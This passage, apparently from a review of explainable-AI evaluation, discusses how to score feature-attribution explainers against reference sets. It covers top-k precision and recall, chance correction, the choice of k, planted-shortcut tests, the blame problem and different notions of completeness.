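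The explainer can also introduce chance, because SHAP usually works from samples and two runs can give different lists. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German credit data with 16 features. For the same model and refused applicant, one run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while another listed savings, checking account status and credit history. If the first list had been the reference set, one run would have scored 1 and the other 0. Two random lists of three from 16 features have nothing in common about half the time, so on this measure the two runs agreed no better than random lists often do. This example is only an illustration, but Hwang and colleagues also found substantial changes among the top features across several datasets and types of model, even when the model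 was confident. An evaluator should average h over several runs before comparing explainers whose scores are close.

### Correcting for chance

Subtracting the expected hits from both the actual hits and the highest possible number puts the score on a more useful scale:

corrected overlap = (h − kr/d) / (min(k, r) − kr/d)

For the loan, this is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67. A value of 0 means the list did as well as chance, 1 means it had as many hits as possible, and a negative value means it did worse than chance. Starting from precision, recall or F1 gives the same answer; for precision, the calculation is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20). The corrected score happens to equal the uncorrected F1 here, but with two hits the corrected score would be 0.33 and the uncorrected F1 would be 0.44.

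The idea has a precedent in feature selection, where an algorithm chooses which features to use when training a model. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, wanted to know how consistent such choices were when the algorithm ran on different splits of the data. She asked for an index that rises with the overlap, has limits that do not depend on k or d, and stays constant on average for random subsets. Her consistency index compares two sets of equal size:

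consistency index = (h − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

In Kuncheva's example there are 10 features, and two runs share two of their first three. The raw overlap is 2 / 3, or 0.67. Two random subsets of three would share 0.9 features on average, so her index is (2 − 0.9) / (3 − 0.9) = 0.52. The corrected overlap above is identical to Kuncheva's index when k = r.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, reviewed 15 measures of this kind, including the F1 formula, which that field calls the Dice index. When they simulated random selections from ten features, the Dice index rose steadily with the number selected, whereas Kuncheva's index stayed near zero. They also reviewed the corrected overlap given here for sets of unequal size, crediting it to Wald and colleagues. They object that it can reach 1 when the sets are not identical. This happens in the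 loan table at k = 10, where the list includes all four reference features and six others, and the corrected overlap is (4 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1.

*Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) avoids this by replacing min(k, r) with the square root of kr, which the overlap can reach only if the two sets are the same. The corrected score is then 0.58 at k = 5 and 0.46 at k = 10. If the evaluator set k, min(k, r) is fairer, because the explainer should not be penalized for the extra features. If the explainer determined the length of the list, the square root is better, because the six extra features at k = 10 are then the explainer's errors.

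Correcting scores for chance can change how we interpret them without changing their order. Han and Kim re-examined five proteins that an earlier study had divided into two successes, a partial failure and two complete failures. On their own models, the supposed partial failure, GATA1, had a corrected score of 0.48, higher than the 0.31 for MAX, one of the successes. They present this as a consequence of the correction, but GATA1 was already ahead on the raw scores, 0.50 to 0.34. The correction mattered more for the two complete failures. Their raw scores of about 0.01 were below the 0.05 or so expected by chance, so they are not evidence of even weak success.

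### What the correction cannot repair

The correction uses only the sizes of the sets, so it does not account for features that can stand in for one another. In the loan example, account age (in the list) may carry nearly the same information as years in the job (in the reference set), but the corrected score still treats them as unrelated.

Explainers often rank such features inconsistently. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) note in *MCIR* that SHAP and LIME may spread importance over near-duplicates, which can make the ranking unstable. If two features split the importance that one would have received, both may drop out of the top five.

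In one version of their measure, Bommert and Rahnenführer handle near-duplicates by pairing features found only in the first set with sufficiently similar features found only in the second. Each feature can be paired only once, and the number of pairs counts towards the overlap. Pairing also raises the overlap expected by chance, which depends on which features resemble each other, so they estimate it by drawing random sets. In the loan example, this would pair the age of the account with years in the job and raise the corrected overlap from 0.67 to 1. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the right information, but less so if it is to describe the model, which may have used only one of the two features. The evaluator also has to decide how similar two features must be to be paired.

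A poor reference set is harder to correct for than chance. Three hits would still give 0.67 if the evaluator had chosen four features that the model ignored. The correction for chance makes luck a less likely explanation for the agreement between the list and the reference set, but it provides no evidence that the reference set was right.

### Choosing k

Setting k equal to r removes the upper limits and leaves one score to report. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* for text classifiers that they had trained to rely on one or two inserted words. This requires the evaluator to know how many features to find, and a user looking for an unknown shortcut would not know that. The score is also coarse when r is small. On one dataset with two inserted words, two explainers had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but a reader had to go down to about 13th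 place in the first explainer's ranking to find both words, and to about 21st in the second's.

A fixed reading length matches what a user will see. Sun uses five words because people tend to focus on a few causes of an event, and found consistent results when repeating part of the analysis with three and nine words, a range based on estimates of short-term memory. However, a fixed length brings back the upper limits, and for text it makes the chance level depend on sentence length. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) studies sentence pairs of 5 to 113 tokens (words or parts of words), of which annotators highlighted four on average. With k = r = 4, a random list would have an expected precision of 0.80 on the shortest text and 0.04 on the longest.

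Kamp and colleagues also measured agreement between explainers at different values of k and found that it generally rose as k approached the length of the text. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out that a low k can leave out important words, while a high k adds unimportant ones and inflates agreement. Kamp and colleagues therefore let each explainer's scores determine the length of its list, keeping a word if its score is above the text's average and higher than the scores of both neighbours. The lists averaged 4.5 words for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. The method relies on word order, so it does not work for a table of loan applicants, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. Because the lists differ in length, precision and recall have to be reported separately.

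Plotting the scores for every k avoids an arbitrary choice of k and shows whether one explainer scores higher at every k or only at some. The plot is easier to interpret if it also includes the curves for a perfect ranking and a random one. Reducing the curve to an average or an area gives weight to explanations longer than any user would read. An explainer that puts the best feature first but orders the next fifty badly may then score lower than one that gets the first feature wrong but orders the next fifty well.

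Trying every k and reporting the one with the best F1 on the same data is the choice most open to abuse. In the loan table, this raises F1 from 0.67 at k = 5 to 0.80 at k = 6. Part of the gain comes from luck in where the reference features fell in the ranking. The effect is largest if the evaluator picks a new k for each prediction. With 20 features and one reference feature, a random ranking has an expected F1 of at most 0.10 at any fixed k, but an average of 0.26 if the evaluator picks the best k each time.

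Using one k for the whole dataset reduces this bias, but a second bias remains. The chance level of F1 rises with k, so an explainer that ranks features at random gets its highest expected F1 by listing every feature. Choosing k by F1 therefore favours long lists for the weakest explainers. An evaluator who tunes k should choose it on one set of predictions and report the scores on another. The choice should be based on the corrected overlap with the square root, which penalises surplus features.

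## Does a high score show that the model used the listed features?

If the reference set contains the features that the model relied on, a high score shows that the explainer found them. If it instead contains the features that a sensible model should rely on, an explanation can get a perfect score and still be completely wrong about the model.

### A faithful list that scores 0 and a lookup table that scores 1

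Suppose a hospital group trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of its hospitals treats the sickest patients and puts a small metal marker in the corner of every image. The model learns that images with the marker usually show pneumonia, and relies on the marker alone. An evaluator divides each image into 100 patches and uses the four patches where radiologists saw signs of pneumonia as the reference set. The marker covers four other patches. With k = 4, an explainer that correctly lists the marker's patches has no hits, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0. A second explainer lists the four diseased patches, which the model did not use, and scores 1 on all three. Its corrected overlap is also 1, because its list matches the radiologists' patches.

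*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a cancer centre prints a timestamp on its X-rays. Developers who suspected the timestamp could compare the model's predictions with and without it, but they need feature explanations to find shortcuts that nobody suspected. A hospital that chose its explainer by agreement with radiologists would prefer the second explainer and would probably never find the marker.

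An explainer can get a perfect score without examining how the model makes its predictions. In the intrusion-detection test by Alquliti and colleagues, a lookup table could store the reference set for each attack type and return the one that matches the detector's prediction. Because the test scored only correctly classified records, the table's precision, recall and F1 at k = r would be 1 for every attack type that has reference features. If an engineer replaced the detector with one that made the same predictions for different reasons, the table would return the same lists and get the same scores.

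Real explainers can have a milder form of the lookup table's fault. An explainer might favour large objects in images or emotional words in reviews, regardless of which features the model uses, and score hits wherever the experts chose them too. Zhou and colleagues note that SmoothGrad's designers presented it as an improvement on plain gradients because its heatmaps were less noisy and easier to read, although it is unclear whether a correct heatmap should be smooth.

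### The blame problem

A low score is just as ambiguous, because the evaluator often can't tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) named this problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. The table shows how the explainer and the model interact.

| What the model relied on | What the explainer reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
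| The reference features | What the model relied on | High |
| The reference features | Something else | Low |
| Other features | What the model relied on | Low |
| Other features | Something else | Usually low, but high if it reports the reference features |

A high score therefore means either that the model used the listed features and the explainer reported them faithfully, or that the model used other features and the explainer failed to report them. Overlap scores alone cannot rule out the second case, so the evaluator needs other evidence before treating a high score as a sign of faithfulness.

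Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how much the model matters. They were responding to an earlier benchmark that had found poor agreement between popular explainers and radiologists. They trained a neural network to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from the network's internal activity. They then made two more versions of the network, training one to produce heatmaps inside the radiologists' outlines of the disease and the other to produce heatmaps outside them.

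The table gives results for two conditions. The hit rate is the share of images in which the most highlighted point falls inside the outline, so it is precision at k = 1. AUC measures how well the network ranks patients with the condition above those without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Collapsed lung tissue: AUC | Hit rate | Enlarged central chest: AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
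| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

All three rows use the same explainer, reference and type of network, and the networks predict about equally well. Yet a researcher who benchmarked Grad-CAM on the second network would recommend it, while one who used the third would reject it. The experiment does not show which explanations were faithful. The training acted on the heatmaps themselves, so it may have changed which parts of the image the networks use, or only what Grad-CAM draws. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks test the combination of model and explainer.

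The reference set can be at fault too. How likely that is depends on how the evaluator obtained it.

### Expert knowledge and annotation

References from experts or annotators contain the evidence that people would use. DFKI's catalogue classifies comparing an explanation with such a reference as a test of plausibility, because the model may have learned a spurious shortcut or found valid evidence that the annotators did not mark. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a text classifier that achieves high accuracy by using small grammatical quirks, which few annotators would think to highlight.

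Plausibility and faithfulness can differ considerably in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that explainers which do well on automated tests of the model often fail to find the words *ERASER*'s annotators marked as evidence.

Biecek and Samek (2024) call the belief in a single "true explanation" a fallacy. They argue that if a heatmap for a tumour classifier misses the tumour, the model itself may be behaving badly, which a developer would want to know. They accept comparing explanations with a reference in highly controlled settings but consider it potentially harmful in real ones.

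Evaluators can reasonably reply that they may want plausibility. Biecek and Samek themselves distinguish explanations for developers, which should be faithful, from explanations for users such as patients and bank customers, which should be simple and easy to understand. Bastings and colleagues mention text annotation as a task in which highlights can help merely by looking plausible. If a tool highlights likely evidence so that annotators can work faster, it matters little whether a classifier used the same words. Evaluators who measure agreement with experts for such a purpose can fairly call the result plausibility.

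An explanation can be plausible and have a high overlap score without being useful. The lookup table gives an analyst a plausible list for every denial-of-service alert, but the list is always the same, so it adds nothing to the name of the attack. A useful explanation must also give information about the particular record. If the analyst takes the list as the detector's reasons for raising the alert, it must be faithful as well.

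### The process that generated the data

With synthetic data, the evaluator writes the rule that produces the labels and so knows which features determine them. As DFKI notes, the evaluator still has to assume that an accurate model has learned this rule. Several studies from before 2025 show how this assumption can fail.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network described earlier, which got every training image right while ignoring the designed objects at the centre. If half of the reference features were at the centre, a list of exactly the features the network used would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5. A list of all the reference features would score 1 on both, even though the network ignored half of them.

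They connect this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many equally accurate models that rely on different information. For example, a network trained to tell squares from circles might use the whole outline of the square, its straight sides or just its corners. Its accuracy would be the same in each case, so accuracy cannot show which pixels belong in the reference set.

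The same problem affects data that look more natural. In one dataset, every dog appeared against one kind of background and every bird against another. Its designers found that a model could predict accurately from the background alone, and they used the background as the reference. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on the data could also predict accurately from the animal alone. An explanation that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right.

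*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) found that the reference explanation may be wrong in a popular benchmark for models that classify the nodes of a network. The data contain 80 small "houses", each made of five nodes and attached to a larger network. The model must predict whether a node is the top, a shoulder or the bottom of a house, or not part of a house. The benchmark counts the whole house as the right explanation.

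When Himmelhuber and colleagues gave the trained model only part of the house around a left-shoulder node, the roof triangle or the square below it was nearly always enough for the right prediction. The house has six edges and the triangle has three, so an explainer that listed only the triangle would have a recall of 0.5. The model may still have used the rest of the house when given all of it, but there is no good reason to count the missing edges as errors. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest testing several shapes on the trained model and using the most compact one that gives confident, correct predictions.

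A high score against the rule that generated the data shows that the explainer found the features that determine the label. That the model used those features is still an assumption. Researchers can support it by planting a feature that the model needs to predict the label correctly, or by taking the reference features from the model itself.

### Planted features

To force the model to use a planted feature, Zhou and colleagues first make the original content less informative. They keep each label with a probability q, which is at least 0.5, and flip it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most q. At q = 0.5, the labels are random. They then add a feature, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A model can predict all the new labels correctly, but only by using the watermark. With q = 0.5 and 200 test images, a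 model that ignored the watermark would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy and practically no chance of reaching 95%.

The reference set also has to allow for a model that uses the absence of a feature. If only the positive images have a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is evidence for a negative label. The reference set therefore includes the watermark's location in every image, even those without the watermark.

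For images, they trained 100 models to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five planted changes: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. For the 70% of models with a test accuracy above 95%, almost all of the importance should have been in the planted region. SHAP did best of the five explainers, placing an average of 69% of the importance there, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random heatmap would have scored about 40%. The 69% is the soft precision described earlier, and the same correction for chance gives (0.69 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.48. The explainers also often detected a watermark better than its absence.

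They also varied q. At q = 0.8, a near-perfect model still needs the watermark but can also learn something from the bird. Under SHAP's own principles, the watermark should then get at least 70% of the credit. If the model gets the watermark first, accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. If it gets the bird first, accuracy is at most 0.8, and the watermark adds at least 0.2. The watermark's average gain is therefore at least 0.35 out of a total of 0.5. As q rose, the share of credit SHAP gave the planted region fell clearly for watermarks, but not for the other changes.

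Their text experiments used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks were over 97% accurate, which was possible only by using these articles. The first explainer they tested was attention, the weights that some networks assign to words. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention.

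The second explainer was a type of model that selects some words and classifies the review from those words alone. In the simple version of the task, most of these models had nearly the highest possible precision and recall. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder by making the articles informative in only half of each review. In the other half, they chose "a" or "the" at random, so the articles were useless as evidence. Some models selected these useless articles and missed informative ones, so their precision fell well below the maximum. A reader of those explanations would have believed that the useless articles affected the prediction.

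Bastings and colleagues kept the original labels of a real dataset and made it 20% larger by adding new examples. For each example, they took a text from the dataset, inserted one or two invented words at random positions, and set the label according to those words. To check that a network relied on the planted words, they tested it on texts that all contained them. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset were at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, so nothing else in these texts indicated the label. Sarpong and Commey consider this kind of evidence important because human annotation cannot provide it.

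The table shows the precision of three explainers at k = r. The ranges cover three datasets and, when two words are planted, two kinds of rule. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and an LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's numerical representation. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by that representation.

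| Explainer | Network | One planted word | Two planted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (size only) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient (size only) | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient × Input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Gradient × Input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

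The best explainer for BERT is among the worst for the LSTM, and a perfect score with one planted word can drop to 0.35 with two. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. A high score in this test is good evidence that an explainer can find this kind of shortcut in this kind of network, but much weaker evidence about a different network.

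The accuracy check is also less conclusive for one of the two-word rules, under which a class word determines the label only if a companion word is also present. All the test texts contain both words, so a network that used only the class word would pass the check too, and the reference would then include a word the network had not used. Bastings and colleagues discouraged networks from learning this shortcut by putting some of the words on their own into ordinary training texts. The explainers' scores also suggest that the shortcut was not the main problem. On one dataset, the gradient had a precision of 0.54 for the LSTM, but Integrated Gradients reached 0.95 for the same network. Integrated Gradients is unlikely to have found both words so consistently if the network used only one, so the gradient's low score is probably due to the method itself.

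Later work has tested partial reliance and absent features. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which is unrelated to Ellinson's *Hide&Seek*, plants a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images and trains a separate classifier at each rate. As the rate rises, the classifier can rely more on the block, and its accuracy on clean images falls. The importance that an explainer gives to real concepts should also fall, so importance and accuracy on clean images should be positively correlated. For PCBM, which explains a classifier through a simpler substitute model, the correlation on photographs of celebrities was −0.84. When every training image had a block, the classifier did badly on clean images, but PCBM gave the real concepts very large weights.

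*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares pairs of sentences that differ by a known change in sentiment. It applies SHAP and other explainers to the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the explainers scored 0.792 at locating inserted sentiment and 0.520 at locating deletions. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness with missing watermarks. An explainer validated on inserted features may still be unreliable when a model's prediction depends on the absence of a feature.

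Planted features can help evaluators judge whether the explainer, the model or the reference is at fault, even when the model they want to evaluate has no planted features. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that must use certain features and check that the explainer finds them. If it does, and the explainer then disagrees with the experts about the real model, the developers have more reason to suspect the model or the reference. The results for BERT and the LSTM suggest that the dry run should use the same type of network as the real model and a similar type of shortcut.

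### The coefficients of a transparent model

Another option is to test the explainer on a model that people can read directly, such as a linear model, and take the reference from its coefficients. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the only kind of evaluation in his review that avoids the blame problem, because the reference describes the same model that the explainer explains.

The evaluator still has to use the coefficients correctly. Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's risk as 0.7 × debt + 0.3 × late payments, with both features measured as distances from the average. For an applicant with values of 0.1 for debt and 2 for late payments, debt adds 0.07 to the risk and late payments add 0.6. If k = r = 1 and the evaluator chooses the feature with the larger coefficient, the reference set contains only debt, and an explainer that correctly lists late payments scores 0. Akhavan Rahnama therefore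 prefers references based on each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature, as earlier work had proposed.

He also warns that success on transparent models may not carry over to the complex models that people need explainers for. For example, a linear model is an unusually easy case for LIME because LIME itself fits a linear model.

Rawal and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025. They argue that an evaluation should respond when the model changes, and they show that agreement scores often don't. They call it absurd that very different models can get the same scores. For example, a linear model might have coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and an explanation might give both features positive importance, with more for the first. The explanation agrees with the coefficients on the features, their order and their signs. If the coefficients change to 0.99 and 0.01,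 the same explanation gets the same scores on all three, although the second feature now hardly matters.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues extend the argument to models with similar accuracy in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026). They compare a model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) to one with (0.5, 0.3). Someone choosing between two equally accurate models may want to know how much each one depends on a sensitive feature. An evaluation that rewards the same explanation for both models does not reward explainers for showing this difference. The paper proposes testing how well the listed features predict the model's output instead.

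For a top-k list, this objection is only partly fair. The list contains no sizes, and "the first feature, then the second" is a correct ranking for both (0.7, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01), so it should get the same score for both. The scores also change if the coefficients swap places. But the objection does show that a high score doesn't prove the whole explanation is faithful. An explainer that reported importances of 0.51 and 0.49 for the model with coefficients 0.99 and 0.01 would get a perfect score for features, order and signs, and its user would think that the two features mattered almost equally.

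One remedy is to compare the sizes as well. If the importances and the coefficients each add up to 1, the evaluator can take the smaller of the two values for each feature and add up these smaller values. The explanation (0.51, 0.49) then scores 0.51 + 0.01 = 0.52 for the second model, while a correct explanation scores 1.

### Interventions on the trained model

For a complex model, the evaluator can obtain the reference by experiment. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this in September 2026, building on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds from 2023. To find out how much a bird's beak matters to a prediction, they remove the beak and see how far the output falls:

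importance of a part = output for the whole input − output without that part

Removing part of an image can confuse a network that wasn't trained on such images, so the FunnyBirds training data include birds with missing parts. The network doesn't have to be accurate, because the reference describes what the network does even when its predictions are wrong.

They applied the idea to three kinds of data. The first was black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second was time series, made by tracing each silhouette's outline and recording its distance from the centre. The third was a table with three numerical features. For the table, an intervention lowered one feature by one step on a 100-step scale.

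Their main score, which they call similarity, is the sum of smaller values described above, rather than precision or recall. A score of 1 means that the explainer distributed the importance exactly as the reference did. They tested nine explainers, counting two variants of T-SHAP separately, but did not test all of them on every kind of data.

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
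| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP (the general version of SHAP) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT (traces the output back through the network) | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| T-SHAP (SHAP for time series), regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
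| LORE (derives rules from similar examples) | – | – | 0.784 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no explainer was consistently close to the reference. The ranking of explainers also depends on the score. LIME has the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the highest value, 0.932, on a second measure, which tests whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. The gradient is at chance on that measure, with 0.500. They explain that LIME groups pixels into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but then gives the wrong importance to the parts of the bird. LIME would therefore do well on a test that checked only whether the highlighted pixels were on the bird.

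The gradient's score of 0.980 on the table needs more caution than they give it. Their reference for the table is the change in output when a feature falls by a hundredth of its range. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. These are nearly the same quantity, so the gradient was almost certain to score highest. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline of zero, and would probably have scored better if the reference had used that comparison. Rawal and colleagues make the related point that a test that alters the input can, with the right choice of alteration, reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly and give that method a perfect score.

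A high score against an intervention-based reference is therefore evidence that the model responds to the listed features, as long as the evaluator says which change it responds to. Removing a feature can lower the output even if slightly reducing its value has no effect, and the reverse is also possible. Removing one part at a time also misses features that can replace each other, which makes these references less reliable for judging whether a list is complete.

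### Another explainer's output

Some evaluators use one explainer as the reference for another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise a tabular-data benchmark whose references depend on LIME being correct, an assumption that other researchers dispute. Bastings and colleagues note that earlier evaluators used standards including gradients and simpler substitute models, and that different standards led to different recommendations.

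Two explainers can agree because they share a fault. In the tests with planted words, Gradient × Input and one version of Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision for BERT on all nine tasks. On short film reviews with one planted word, each ranked that word first in only 29% of cases. Their rankings were presumably almost identical, so using one as the reference for the other would have given a score close to 1, even though both usually missed the word that determined the prediction.

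Agreement means more when the explainers work in different ways, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. LIME uses only the network's outputs, while the gradient is calculated inside the network. On the same reviews, both ranked the planted word first at least 98% of the time. But the evaluator only knows that they were right because Bastings and colleagues had planted the word and checked that the network used it.

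## Does high recall show that the explanation is complete?

Alquliti and colleagues describe their version of recall as the completeness of an explanation. But researchers use "completeness" for at least four different properties, and recall measures only one of them.

### Four kinds of completeness

- Coverage means that the list includes the features in the reference set, which is what recall measures. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) has a stricter version, which compares the explainer's scores with the true ones on every pixel that influenced the output.
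- Sufficiency means that the listed features are enough to fix the prediction, whatever values the others take. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes completeness in this way.
- Additivity is the property that Sarpong and Commey call completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output.
- Exhaustiveness means that the explanation gives every set of features that would have been enough. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call such an explanation the complete reason. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) objected that evaluations could not tell users whether a prediction had further explanations.

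Some definitions of completeness combine sufficiency and necessity. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) calls a set of pixels complete if the classifier gives the same answer when given only those pixels and a different answer when they are hidden. When the complete set was hidden in an image of a ladybug, the network labeled the image a leaf beetle.

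Additivity does not determine which features belong in the reference set. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to the model x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. Both explanations satisfy additivity. But if an evaluator used the features with non-zero scores as the reference set, the list {x1} would have a recall of 0.5 with the first baseline and 0 with the second.

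### Three models with the same recall

Explanations with the same recall can differ in sufficiency, even when the model has only two inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Three models each use both inputs, so the reference set for each is {x1, x2}. If an explainer lists only x1, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5 for all three models.

We can measure how far the list determines the prediction by holding x1 at its observed value, letting x2 vary, and calculating the probability of the observed output. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) measures sufficiency in much the same way, by setting a feature to the chosen value in many data points and checking how often this produces the original output.

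| Model | Input | Output | Probability of that output, nothing fixed | Probability with x1 fixed | Output if only x1 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (1 if either input is 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| AND (1 if both inputs are 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| XOR (1 if the inputs differ) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A list containing only x1 has a recall of 0.5 for OR, AND and XOR, because it omits half of the reference set. For OR, the list is still sufficient to determine the output. For AND, knowing x1 doubles the probability of the output, but only to 0.5. For XOR, x1 alone gives no information about the output, although changing it reverses the prediction.

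Exact SHAP scores don't show whether the explanation is complete either. They are 0.125 for each feature in the OR model, 0.375 in the AND model and 0.25 in the XOR model, and they satisfy additivity in all three. The two features tie in each model, so if an explainer can name only one, the choice is arbitrary.

### Unequal contributions

Recall gives every reference feature the same weight, so a list can have higher recall than another and still account for less of the model's output. Suppose a model computes the score 10x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, every input is 1, and every baseline value is 0. The output is 13, and the reference set contains all four features. The list {x2, x3, x4} has a recall of 0.75 but accounts for 3/13 of the output, or 23%. The list {x1} has a recall of 0.25 but accounts for 10/13, or 77%.

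One remedy is a weighted recall, which divides the contributions of the listed reference features by the total for all reference features. The evaluator must then decide how to treat contributions that cancel. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that rates a beer by adding up scores for its appearance, smell and taste. For a review that praises an "amazing" appearance (+1) and a good smell (+0.6) but reports a bad taste (−0.6), the total is 1. An explanation that lists only the words about appearance has a weighted recall of 1, even though the model used all three aspects. If the evaluator ignores the signs, the recall is 1 / 2.2, or 0.45.

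Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compare contributions instead of selected features. They use models that are sums of known parts, so they can calculate the true contribution of each part. On models trained on three real tabular datasets, SHAP's average distance from the truth was at most 0.003, on a scale where 0 means the right proportions. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. In their synthetic models, all the explainers did worse as more features interacted. When one part of a model combines two features, they compare only the sum of the two features' scores with that part's contribution. An explainer that assigned the whole contribution to one of the two features would therefore score no worse.

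The right reference also depends on whether the evaluator wants to explain a score or a decision. If a bank approves every applicant whose score from the four-feature model is at least 5, x1 alone decides the outcome, because the other features add at most 3. A complete explanation of the approval then needs only x1, even though explaining the score completely takes all four features.

### Minimal sufficient sets

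Researchers who study explanations with formal logic have made sufficiency precise. A set of feature values is sufficient if every possible input that has those values gets the same prediction. In symbols, for an input v and a set of features S:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then model(x) = model(v)

The set is minimal if dropping any one feature removes this guarantee. A minimal set is usually called an "abductive explanation". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as alternative names.

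Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: a previous application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. His admission has two minimal sufficient sets, {exam, applied before} and {exam, work experience}. Either set would have been enough to admit him, whatever his other characteristics.

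Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature relevant if it is in at least one minimal sufficient set and necessary if it is in all of them. The exam is necessary for Greg's admission. His earlier application and his work experience are relevant but not necessary. His grades are irrelevant, although grades are part of the college's rule and decide the outcome for other applicants. If an evaluator used all four features in the rule as the reference set, an explainer that correctly left out Greg's grades could have a recall of at most 0.75.

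An evaluator who can test for sufficiency can easily find one minimal sufficient set. The evaluator starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, leaving a feature out if the rest still fix the prediction. The result may depend on the order. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when at least two of the inputs x1, x2 and x3 are 1. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, so all three features are relevant but none is necessary. Dropping x3 first gives {x1, x2}, while dropping x2 first gives {x1, x3}.

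Suppose the evaluator happens to find {x1, x2} and uses it as the reference set, while the explainer returns {x1, x3}. The two sets are equally valid, but precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Choosing two of the three features at random would score 0.67 on average, so a correct explanation scores worse than chance, with a corrected overlap of −0.5.

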